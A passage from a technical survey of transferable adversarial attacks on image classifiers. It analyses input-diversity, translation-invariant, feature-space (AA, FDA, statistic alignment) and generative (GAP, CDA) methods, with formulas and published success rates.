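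$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big) = W * \nabla_x J(x,t).$$

The right-hand side is a convolution whose kernel is the grid of weights $W$. It replaces the gradient at each pixel with a weighted average of the gradients around it. The attack then applies the usual momentum and sign steps to the result, so TI adds almost no computation.

Dong and colleagues support the derivation's assumption by showing that the losses of four networks change little when a picture moves by up to 10 pixels. But a stable loss is poor evidence for the smoothing. If shifting a picture never changed the loss, the gradient would shift with the picture. Moving the gradient back would then return the original gradient, and averaging would smooth nothing. In practice, TI blurs the gradient, much as Sharma and colleagues did.

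TI made DIM more effective against defences. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and $p = 0.7$, it raised DIM's untargeted success rate from 24.2% to 46.9% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and from 9.7% to 38.3% on the denoiser that had won the 2017 contest. With four surrogates at once, average success over eight defences rose from 62% to 82%.

### Why a large kernel can hurt

Dong and colleagues tried kernels from 1 by 1 (no smoothing) to 21 by 21. Success against the defended networks rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 and then levelled off, so they chose 15 by 15. They used 7 by 7 for normally trained victims, reasoning that these networks rely on much the same parts of an image as the surrogate.

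Even the small kernel gave mixed results there. Adding it to DIM raised success by 8 to 12 points on VGG-16 and an older ResNet-152, but the change ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.8 on the three Inception networks and a newer ResNet-152.

Blurring removes fine detail by an amount that depends on the kernel. Suppose the gradient is a checkerboard of +1 and −1 with 0.1 added everywhere. A uniform 3 by 3 kernel shrinks the checkerboard's amplitude to 1/9, which leaves values of about 0.21 and −0.01. The signs still alternate, so the attack still adds a checkerboard to the image. A uniform 15 by 15 kernel shrinks the amplitude to 1/225, which makes every value positive, so the attack changes every pixel in the same direction.

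Losing the fine pattern matters more against normally trained victims than against adversarially trained ones. Jiang and Chen measured how much of the gradient's spectrum lies in the upper half of the frequency range, using a logarithmic scale. The share was 37% to 57% for normally trained ImageNet networks and 17% to 35% for adversarially trained ones. A heavily blurred perturbation thus resembles the gradients of an adversarially trained victim but lacks much of the detail that a normally trained one responds to.

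Success rates mostly follow this pattern. In Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests from ResNet-50, adding TI to MIM lowered success on Swin, a vision transformer, from 28.1% to 19.0%, and on MobileNet-v2 from 53.4% to 46.9%. It raised success on four of five defences, with the largest gain, from 13.3% to 32.3%, on one that cleans pictures with a diffusion model. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) tested kernels up to 31 by 31. Success generally levelled off or fell beyond 15 by 15, but kept rising on an adversarially trained victim. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses a kernel for a different purpose, to spread the part of a step that exceeds ε over neighbouring pixels, but still found 3 by 3 best against normal victims and 7 by 7 better against adversarially trained ones.

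Zhao and colleagues therefore advise a smaller kernel for normally trained victim models, and the targeted tests in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) set its size to 5. The original 15 by 15 kernel may be enough on its own to make a DIM-TI baseline look weak against these models.

### Do random inputs prevent overfitting?

Xie and colleagues explain DIM by analogy with training. A network that trains for too long on too few photographs picks up accidental details, and training it on randomly cropped and resized copies helps prevent this. In an attack, the perturbation takes the place of the weights, and the surrogate takes the place of the photographs. Some perturbations work only if every pixel lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters, and they fail once the picture grows by a few per cent. An attack that has to succeed at many sizes and positions can't depend on them. Xie and colleagues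 also suggest, without testing it, that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, so a perturbation that still works after small transformations is more likely to push the image across other networks' boundaries too.

The parameter sweeps fit the argument. Raising $p$ made the attack worse on its surrogates and better on the victim, as expected if it stopped exploiting details of the surrogates. Adding steps reduces transfer for I-FGSM, but it increased transfer for DI²-FGSM.

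Jiang and Chen found many surrogates from which random resizing reduced transfer. In untargeted attacks with ε at 16, they compared MIM with a version that transformed the picture at every step. With a normally trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on four normally trained victims rose from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it fell from 76.0% to 65.7%. These reductions count against the argument that random resizing affects transfer only by preventing overfitting, since it should then at worst make no difference on a surrogate with few peculiar details to exploit.

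They propose that resizing helps by averaging out noise in the gradient but hurts by distorting it. To measure both effects, they averaged the gradients of 20 random copies of each picture. The distortion was similar for normal and adversarially trained surrogates. Averaging cut the variance of the gradient to about 6% of its original level on the normal ResNet-50, but on the adversarially trained one the variance rose by 38%, because there was little noise to remove and the random resizing added some. This account is compatible with the overfitting explanation if the noise consists of details peculiar to the surrogate. It also includes the distortion, which the original argument leaves out and which would explain why resizing can reduce transfer.

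The account is incomplete. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had noise and distortion values typical of a surrogate that resizing should help, but resizing lowered its score by 6.6 points. A rule that Jiang and Chen derived from their theory correctly predicted whether resizing would help or hurt for only two of seven new surrogates.

They also tested resizing and shifting separately, using a version that enlarges the image, as the original does. With normal surrogates, random shifting added 8.5 points, about twice the 4.4 points from random resizing. With adversarially trained surrogates, resizing lowered the result by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3.

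Another explanation, one of several listed in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), treats each random transformation as an extra layer in front of the surrogate. The attack then uses a slightly different network at every step, much as it would with an ensemble. Both this explanation and the overfitting argument predict better transfer from normal surrogates, so DIM's original results don't favor either one.

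There is less evidence from targeted attacks. In a test on 1,000 images with random target classes, Jiang and Chen found that resizing and padding raised MIM's targeted success from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 from 0.6% to 1.2%. With the adversarially trained surrogate, resizing and padding lowered the rate from 5.2% to 3.6%. In much longer runs, Zhao and colleagues found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while TI alone made little difference. They suggest that DI works better because it draws a new transformation at every step, whereas TI applies the same kernel throughout.

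## AA and FDA: steering a network's internal features

AA and FDA work on a layer partway through the surrogate network, whereas MIM and DIM compute their gradients from its final output. Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues at Duke University developed AA and FDA in three papers from 2019 and 2020. The premise is that networks trained on the same kind of images learn similar internal features, even if their last layers turn those features into labels in different ways.

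A convolutional network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a feature map, which is a coarse grid laid over the picture with one number per channel at each position. At one layer of ResNet-50, for example, the grid is 14 by 14 with 1,024 channels, so the feature map holds 200,704 numbers. In the formulas below, $f_\ell(x)$ is the feature map that layer $\ell$ of the surrogate computes for the picture $x$.

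### AA: copying the features of one photograph

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, introduced the Activation Attack, or AA. (Gu and colleagues credit the idea jointly to this paper and one from 2017.) The attacker takes a photograph $x_t$ of the target class and alters the original picture until its features at one layer resemble the photograph's. The loss is the Euclidean distance between the two feature maps,

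$$J_{AA}(x') = \lVert f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x_t) \rVert_2 .$$

AA is otherwise the same as MIM with $\mu = 1$. It doesn't use the layers after $\ell$, and its loss doesn't include the target label. It relies on the victim to assign the target label to any image whose features are close enough to those of a target-class photograph.

The attacker keeps a small set of photographs for each class, 20 in the ImageNet tests, and uses the one whose features are *farthest* from those of the original picture.

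Inkawhich and colleagues ran AA for ten steps and reported their main results at ε = 0.07 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. That is about 17.9 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly more than the usual 16. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in only ten classes. The surrogates were VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, a deep network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They tried AA at layers throughout each surrogate and kept the best one. With ResNet-50 as the victim, the targeted success rates were:

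| Surrogate and data | Best layer (0 is nearest the input) | MIM | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 21 of 22 | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 6 of 14 | 37.7% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 7 of 22 | 2.3% | 2.6% |

AA's large lead on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.3 points on ImageNet, a difference that chance could explain with 15,000 test images. AA still made the victim model misclassify far more images than MIM did, 80.6% against 47.8%. It moved images out of their original class without getting them into the target class.

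The *Supplemental Material* (2019) to the paper shows that AA usually missed the target on the surrogate too. Its success rate there was only 20.1% on ImageNet, compared with more than 99% on CIFAR-10. MIM's rate on ImageNet was 99.99%. Of the pictures for which AA hit the target on the surrogate, 8.6% also hit it on the victim. That means 1.7% of all pictures hit the target on both networks, so roughly a third of AA's hits on the victim must have come from pictures that missed on the surrogate.

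Inkawhich and colleagues attribute AA's poor results on ImageNet to its use of a single target photograph. With 1,000 classes, feature space has many more boundaries, and ten steps within ε may not bring an image close enough to the photograph's features to land in the target class's region. They also measured the angles between feature maps and found no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet-121 where images of the same class clustered well apart from other classes, so moving towards one example of a class doesn't necessarily mean moving towards the class. They suggested aiming at the average of many target-class examples instead.

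AA does work on another ten-class set, SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. The researchers chose the layer by how well it separated the classes, without first testing every layer against a victim. Averaged over five victims, AA beat MIM by 10.3 points with DenseNet-121 as the source model and by 13.4 with VGG-19. PGD was a stronger baseline than MIM on VGG-19, and AA beat it by an average of 7.3 points.

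### FDA: a classifier for each layer and class

The Feature Distribution Attack, introduced in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaces the single photograph with a learned model of the whole target class. (An unrelated method from the previous year, the Feature Disruptive Attack in *FDA* (2019), has the same initials. It corrupts features at every layer and doesn't steer them towards a class.)

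Before the attack, the attacker freezes the surrogate and uses labeled ImageNet images to train a small extra network, $g_{\ell,t}$, which predicts the probability that a feature map from layer $\ell$ comes from an image of class $t$. The attack then alters the image to raise this probability. The simplest version minimizes $-\log g_{\ell,t}(f_\ell(x'))$, the binary cross-entropy with a positive label. Gradients flow back through $g_{\ell,t}$ and then the surrogate's first $\ell$ layers to the pixels.

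Two variants also push the picture away from its starting point. FDA+ms lowers the estimated probability of the original class, which requires a classifier for that class as well. The better variant, FDA+fd, rewards distance from the original features:

$$L_{FDA+fd} = -\log g_{\ell,t}(f_\ell(x')) \;-\; \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}.$$

If the original feature map has length 50 and the altered one lies 30 away from it, the fraction is 0.6. In later papers, "FDA" without further detail usually refers to this variant.

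The distance term greatly improves the attack, even though its weight η is only 0.000001. One likely explanation is that the first term's gradient nearly vanishes as the extra classifier becomes confident. With respect to the classifier's raw score, that gradient has size $1-g$, where $g$ is the estimated probability, so it falls from 0.5 at $g=0.5$ to 0.0000001 at $g=0.9999999$. By then the distance term supplies most of the gradient, and because the attack uses MIM's normalization, even a tiny gradient makes a full-sized contribution to the update. The picture would therefore first enter the target's region of feature space and then keep moving away from where it began.

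The tests used DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 in turn as the surrogate, with ε at 16 and ten steps. Inkawhich and colleagues first tested ten ImageNet classes, including "bulldog", "fire truck" and "parachute". They probed 38 layers across the three networks, so even this reduced test needed 380 extra classifiers. The best variant, FDA+fd, had an average targeted success rate of 34% from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and 2.3% from VGG-19, using each surrogate's best layer.

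They then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes, but only at the best layer of the two stronger surrogates. With a random target for every picture, the targeted success rates were close to the ten-class results.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| MIM | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
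| FDA | 15.5% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA+ms | 21.7% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA+fd | 29.0% | 30.9% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

These are very large gains over MIM for the same ε and number of steps. However, FDA also learns from the labelled training set, while MIM needs only one image and a surrogate.

Each extra classifier has only two hidden layers of 200 units, but it can still have many weights because the first hidden layer connects to every number in the feature map. At ResNet-50's best layer, those connections require about 40 million weights (200 times 200,704), more than ResNet-50 itself has.

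### Why middle layers transfer better than the output

For the ImageNet networks, FDA's best layers are well past the input but before the last stage. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 each have four groups of layers, and the best layer is at the end of the third group in DenseNet-121 and near the end of the third in ResNet-50. The best layer for a given surrogate was the same for every victim tested, so an attacker can find it by testing the attack on two networks of their own.

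*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* explains this as a trade-off. Early layers detect edges and textures but don't yet represent classes such as "fire truck". The features come to represent classes somewhere in the middle of the network. Later layers turn those features into a label in a way specific to each network, so attacking these layers exploits details that another network doesn't share.

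To test this, the researchers measured what they call disruption, the amount by which an attack raises the estimated probability of the target class at a given layer:

$$g_{\ell,t}(f_\ell(x')) - g_{\ell,t}(f_\ell(x)).$$

They also trained extra classifiers on the victims, so they could follow the altered picture through a victim layer by layer. Attacks on the surrogate's output caused the largest disruption in the surrogate's last layers, but not necessarily in the victim's. Attacks on the best middle layer raised the target's probability throughout both networks. When they attacked an early layer, the resemblance to the target faded in later layers, though the victim still often misclassified the picture.

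A second measurement compared the extra classifiers' predictions with the surrogate's final output on 500 pictures. They agreed little in early layers and closely in late ones. The agreement began to rise sharply just after the layer that transferred best, as expected if the features at that layer still describe the picture more than they predict the particular network's output. With only three surrogates, this evidence is only suggestive. Middle layers also aren't always best, since on CIFAR-10 AA did best at DenseNet-121's last layer before the output. The ten classes became well separated only near the end of that network, so the best layer seems to depend on where the classes separate.

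### Why VGG surrogates do badly

FDA reached only 2.3% from VGG-19 but 34% from DenseNet-121, partly because attacks made on VGG-19 affected the victims less. They raised the target's estimated probability in the victims by at most about 40 percentage points at any layer, compared with about 80 for the other two surrogates.

VGG-19 also separates the classes less well. The researchers estimated separation by counting the small attack steps needed to move a picture into a high-confidence region of another class, then subtracting the number needed for its own class. A large difference means the classes lie far apart. VGG-19 had much smaller differences than the other two networks, and DenseNet-121 generally had the largest. If the target's region lies close to those of other classes, a picture that moves towards it on the surrogate can easily end up in a neighbouring class on the victim.

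Zhao and colleagues saw the same weakness in attacks on the output and suggested a different cause, the lack of skip connections in VGG networks. ResNets and DenseNets have these connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, and earlier work had found that they help attacks transfer.

The SVHN results cast doubt on skip connections as the full explanation. AA made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 83.4% of images made on VGG-19 and 83.0% of those made on DenseNet-121, so VGG-19's lack of skip connections didn't prevent transfer on this easier task. VGG-19 separated the ten digit classes well from about its sixth probed layer onward, and class separation would explain both the success on digits and the failure on ImageNet. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is not conclusive.

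### FDA(N)+xent: several layers and the output together

The low agreement between FDA's best layer and the network's output has a drawback. A picture can have features that look like the target class halfway through the surrogate and still receive some other label at the end. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, therefore applied FDA at $N$ layers at once and added the surrogate's ordinary cross-entropy $J$. The attack maximizes

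$$\sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell \left[ g_{\ell,t}(f_\ell(x')) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2} \right] - \gamma\, J(x',t),$$

where the layers have equal weights $\lambda_\ell = 1/N$ and γ is 0.0001. "FDA(N)" means the part in the sum, and "+xent" means the last term.

Every layer needs its own classifier for every possible target. With 1,000 classes, one surrogate needs 4,000 extra classifiers for four layers, or 5,000 for five. The new classifiers use convolutions, which greatly reduces the number of weights. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each one for 8,000 rounds on batches of 64 pictures, which is about half a million pictures per classifier, or roughly two billion for 4,000 classifiers trained separately.

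They chose the layers by a greedy search on 200 held-out images. They started with the best single layer and repeatedly added the layer that helped most in combination with those already chosen, up to five layers, where the gains levelled off. They ran the search once per surrogate, using DenseNet-121 as the victim during the search for ResNet-50, and vice versa. The results for those two pairs may therefore be slightly inflated, and the other victims are a fairer test.

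The main test used ε = 16 and ten steps. For each pair of networks it covered 15,000 validation images with five random targets each, or 75,000 attacks. The targeted success rates were:

| Surrogate → victim | MIM | FDA, one layer | FDA, five layers | One layer + xent | Five layers + xent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 19.4% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 1.5% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
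| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152 | 3.2% | 17.1% | 29.7% | 42.3% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50 → MobileNet-v2 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 22.9% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 20.4% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 1.3% | 20.6% | 44.4% | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 | 5.5% | 35.3% | 68.2% | 65.3% | 77.1% |
| DenseNet-121 → MobileNet-v2 | 1.0% | 10.7% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 24.4% |

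Adding layers and adding cross-entropy both help everywhere, but their benefits partly overlap. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, adding a fourth layer, the only one in the surrogate's last block, raised FDA's success rate from 22.2% to 43.7%. Cross-entropy added 19.5 points to the three-layer attack but only 5.7 to the four-layer attack. Apparently the attack needs to keep steering the image toward the target class through the last part of the network, and it can do so using either a late layer or the output itself.

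The disruption measurements are consistent with this. With FDA at one layer, the target's estimated probability was high in the middle layers of both the surrogate and the victim, then dropped sharply over the last few layers. Adding cross-entropy removed much of that drop in both networks. So attacking the output helps transfer, as long as the middle layers already point to the target class.

Inkawhich and colleagues also compared adding layers with adding surrogates. They ran MIM on ensembles of up to five networks and found that FDA(N)+xent, using one network, beat the ensembles by a wide margin in almost all cases. The ensemble improved most when they added a network from the victim's own family, much as in Liu and colleagues' 2016 study.

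### Surrogates trained on other data

All of these tests assume that the surrogate and victim were trained on the same ImageNet pictures, which favours the attacker. The 2020 paper is unusual in dropping this assumption. Inkawhich and colleagues built two data sets of 15 broad classes each, which shared ten class names but no pictures. The "bird" class, for example, contained jays and magpies in one set and robins and chickadees in the other.

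They trained a ResNet-50 on the first set and used it to attack a DenseNet-121 trained on the second. MIM hit the target 11.7% of the time, one-layer FDA 45.8%, and five-layer FDA with cross-entropy 63.1%. These rates aren't comparable with the 1,000-class figures, because there are far fewer wrong classes an image could be assigned to.

When the surrogate covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victim only 15, adding cross-entropy made the attack less successful. Five-layer FDA succeeded 45.5% of the time against the second set's DenseNet-121, but only 36.3% with cross-entropy. The researchers think the surrogate's internal features were still a useful guide, but its output was not because the two networks' decision boundaries were too different. Attacks from a 15-class surrogate to a 1,000-class victim succeeded much less often, at 12.6% for the full attack and 0.9% for MIM. Scoring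 in this direction was strict, with only five of ImageNet's more than 150 dog classes counting as a hit for the target "dog".

### Statistic alignment: ignoring where the features are

Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, returned to AA's single target photograph and used no extra classifiers, but they objected to AA's use of Euclidean distance. This measure compares two feature maps position by position, although a picture of a dog can show the dog on the left or the right. AA therefore uses part of its limited budget moving features to match their positions in the target photograph. Choosing the farthest photograph makes this worse, because for a cat on the left AA tends to choose a dog on the right.

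Suppose one channel has the values (4, 0, 0, 0) at four positions for the altered picture and (0, 0, 0, 4) for the target photograph. The Euclidean distance between them is about 5.7, although the same feature is present to the same degree in both. Both sets of values have mean 1 and variance 3.

The simpler of Gao and colleagues' two attacks, Global-wise Alignment (GAA), compares exactly those statistics. It computes the mean μ and variance σ of every channel over all positions, for the altered picture $S$ and the target photograph $T$, and minimizes

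$$L_{GAA} = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert + \lVert \sigma_S - \sigma_T \rVert .$$

In the example this loss is already zero.

Pair-wise Alignment (PAA) treats the feature map as a bag of $M$ vectors, one for each position, and compares the two bags. If $s_i$ are the vectors of the altered picture and $t_j$ those of the target photograph, the loss is

$$L_{PAA} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j),$$

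a quantity statisticians call the squared maximum mean discrepancy. The function $k$, the kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. The loss falls as vectors from different pictures become as similar to each other as vectors from the same picture. Rearranging the positions changes nothing, because the sums run over all pairs.

Gao and colleagues tried three kernels, and the squared dot product, $k(s,t) = (s^\top t)^2$, worked best. With this kernel, the loss is the squared distance between two tables of how strongly each pair of channels is active together on average. The paper justifies PAA by a theorem that the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. That holds for the Gaussian kernel but not for the squared dot product, which depends only on these averages. But the Gaussian kernel did worse in every test with random targets, so the attack evidently doesn't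 transfer because it matches the full distribution.

The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet pictures, random targets, 20 steps and the same ε of 0.07 as AA's paper. Four of the twelve pairs of networks show the pattern in targeted success rates:

| Surrogate → victim | MIM | AA | GAA | PAA (squared dot product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
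| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

PAA beat AA on all twelve pairs, by up to 5.4 points, which supports the objection to Euclidean distance. The paper's headline lead of 6.92 points is over translation-invariant smoothing with a 15 by 15 kernel, a weak baseline against normally trained networks. MIM was the strongest baseline, beating AA on every pair and PAA on all three pairs with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

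The ranking also depends on how the attacker chooses targets. When the target was the class the network ranked second most likely, MIM succeeded 52.8% of the time in transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, PAA 38.0% and AA 18.9%. PAA did better than MIM when the target was the hundredth most likely class (11.2% to 5.2%) or the least likely class (1.7% to 0.2%). Random targets are mostly unlikely classes, so using them favours attacks on features. Gao and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

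The best layer also differs between papers. For DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, it was at the end of the second block in AA's paper, at the end of the third in FDA's, and near the end of the fourth in Gao and colleagues' work. An attacker thus has to search for the best layer again for each loss, even if that choice of layer then holds for every victim.

FDA was not among the baselines. The FDA paper reports 24.3% for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with PAA's 7.4%, and FDA used a slightly smaller ε and half the steps. The test images differed, but such a large gap suggests that modeling the whole class improves transfer much more than a better way of comparing two images does.

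### Missing code and later comparisons

Gao and colleagues published their code. Zhao and colleagues wanted to compare plain iterative attacks with FDA(N)+xent but found no code for it, so they used a side experiment from the 2020 paper that can be repeated without FDA's classifiers. The experiment starts from random noise, sets no limit on ε and runs for 200 steps. FDA with four layers and cross-entropy had reached 65.8% in it from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. In Zhao and colleagues' own runs, the plain attacks beat that published figure.

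At the usual ε of 16, FDA(N)+xent's published rates come from ten-step runs, and the comparison with longer plain attacks didn't include it. These figures therefore don't show whether FDA(N)+xent would also have improved with hundreds of steps.

Naseer and colleagues, who compare FDA with CDA and TTP, probably also relied on published numbers. For FDA with DenseNet-121 as the source model, they list 34.0% on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which is the average over the two in FDA's paper.

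Rebuilding FDA from its description may not reproduce the published results, because they depend on how the classifiers are trained and how the attack is run. Inkawhich and colleagues' own two papers both use one-layer FDA to attack DenseNet-121 from the same layer of ResNet-50, with the same ε and ten steps. The first reports 24.3%, while the second reports 19.4% with redesigned classifiers, a larger step size and a new sample of images.

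## GAP and CDA: training a generator through a classifier

MIM, DIM, AA and FDA all optimize each picture separately and reuse nothing from one picture for the next. A generative attack instead optimizes the weights of a second neural network, the generator, on a large set of pictures. The trained generator can then alter any new picture in a single forward pass. The oldest generative baseline in most comparisons is GAP, which Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. Speed was one of its main attractions, since the GAP generator took 0.28 milliseconds per picture on a Titan Xp graphics card, while the strongest optimization attack of the time could take several minutes.

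### How GAP trains its generator

The generator takes an image-sized array and outputs a raw perturbation of the same size. Poursaeed and colleagues borrowed two architectures from work on image-to-image translation. The ResNet generator, which usually did better, shrinks its input to a coarser grid of features, processes these in a series of residual blocks and enlarges the result to full size. CDA and TTP also use this generator. The alternative, U-Net, adds skip connections from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

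If $f(x)$ is the generator's raw output for a picture $x$, GAP first scales it to fit the budget,

$$\delta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_\infty}\right) f(x),$$

then adds δ to the picture and clips the sum to valid pixel values. As in an iterative attack, the surrogate classifies the result, and backpropagation carries the gradient of a loss back to the altered pixels. GAP then continues into the generator and changes its weights instead of the pixels. The surrogate's weights stay frozen throughout, and after training the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

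GAP's name recalls generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. In GAP, the second network is an ordinary classifier that is not trained during the attack. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding the usual GAN loss to their own, but it made the results worse.

Scaling guarantees that every perturbation stays within ε. A concurrent paper, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), instead added a penalty to its loss for the size of the perturbation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAP++* that a penalty during training can't guarantee that the generator will stay within ε on a new picture.

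Scaling has the drawback that one large value shrinks all the others. Suppose the raw output for three pixel values is (40, 4, −2) and ε is 10. GAP multiplies everything by 0.25, which gives (10, 1, −0.5). To use the whole budget, the generator has to output values of nearly equal size everywhere, and Poursaeed and colleagues found that it learned to do this.

### One perturbation for every picture, or one for each

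GAP comes in two forms. In the universal form, the generator's input is a fixed pattern of random noise, so it outputs a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every picture. In the image-dependent form, the input is the picture, and each picture gets its own perturbation. The universal task is harder because the same perturbation has to work on pictures of very different objects.

For a target class $t$, both forms minimize the logarithm of the cross-entropy,

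$$L_{GAP} = \log J(x+\delta,\, t).$$

The logarithm changes which pictures influence the training most. Let $p$ be the probability that the surrogate gives the target class. The gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit has size $1-p$, so it is 0.999 at $p = 0.001$ and only 0.1 at $p = 0.9$. The logarithm divides this gradient by the cross-entropy, which makes it 0.14 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.95 at $p = 0.9$, and it approaches 1 as $p$ does. If GAP applies the logarithm to each picture separately, as in the formula, pictures that already hit the target still influence the weights strongly, while those with the lowest $p$ influence them less.

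The untargeted version either minimizes $-\log J(x+\delta, y)$, where $y$ is the true class, or targets the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. Poursaeed and colleagues report that the two options perform about equally well.

### GAP's results on ImageNet

All of the paper's targeted ImageNet rates were measured on Inception-v3, the same network used to compute the loss during training. With ε at 10, the universal perturbations made it output the target class for 52.0% of the 50,000 validation images, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. The image-dependent perturbations did so for 89.1%. For the target "knot", the rates were 63.6% and 95.0%, and for "teapot" they were 62.2% and 90.6%.

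Giving the generator the image doesn't always improve the attack. In untargeted tests on VGG-16 at the same ε, the universal form changed the predicted label for 83.7% of images and the image-dependent form for 80.8%. The best image-dependent generator can't be worse than the best universal one, because it could output the universal pattern for every image. Training evidently didn't always find the best generator, since the image-dependent form scored lower here.

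Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for untargeted universal perturbations. They capped each perturbation's $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, at 2,000. This is a root-mean-square change of about 5 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows how often each perturbation changed the predicted label.

| Training classifier | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
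| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The high transfer rates are between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same architecture. For the last row, the generator minimized a weighted sum of the losses from both networks. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that joint training improves transfer, but the only held-out network in that row is ResNet-152, where joint training gains 1.9 points over training on VGG-16 alone.

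GAP's targeted transfer rates come from later papers. In their 2021 comparison, Naseer and colleagues trained GAP against ResNet-50 with ε = 16, and the attack made four other networks predict the target class for 58% to 72% of images.

One reason a generator might transfer so well is that its perturbations look like the target class. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed this in the universal perturbations, and saw features of both the target and the input picture in the image-dependent ones. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, using their own generator, trained on Inception-v3 with plain cross-entropy. They took the perturbations for 1,000 pictures, stretched each to the full range of pixel values and fed it to other classifiers without the picture. The average probability of the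 target class was 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. With MIM's perturbations it was below 0.01. A generator's weights have to work on thousands of pictures, which favours patterns that represent the class over details that suit a single picture.

### CDA: subtracting the clean logits

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) keeps GAP's ResNet generator and frozen surrogate but changes the loss, the way of enforcing ε and, in many experiments, the training images. Later papers usually call the attack CDA, for cross-domain attack, but CD-AP and CDTP also appear in results tables. The 2019 paper uses the name "relativistic adversarial perturbations" and calls the surrogate a "discriminator", a term from GANs.

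CDA's generator outputs a whole image instead of a perturbation, and the attack then clips it to within ε of the original, as I-FGSM does. With raw changes of (40, 4, −2) and ε at 10, clipping gives (10, 4, −2), while GAP's scaling gives (10, 1, −0.5). Clipping lets each pixel value change by up to ε regardless of the others. However, it blocks the gradient wherever the raw change exceeds ε, because slightly adjusting the generator's output there doesn't affect the clipped image. Yang and colleagues replaced clipping with a smooth function, ε times the hyperbolic tangent of the output, which leaves some gradient there. They consider this one of the main reasons their generator transfers better than CDA's.

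The new loss compares the surrogate's response to the altered picture with its response to the clean one. Let $a$ be the logits for the clean picture and $a'$ those for the altered picture. CDA subtracts one from the other and computes the cross-entropy of the difference, which the paper calls relativistic cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{RCE}(a',a,y) = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}.$$

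In an untargeted attack, the generator learns to make this as large as possible. The label $y$ can be the surrogate's own prediction for the clean picture, so the training pictures need no labels.

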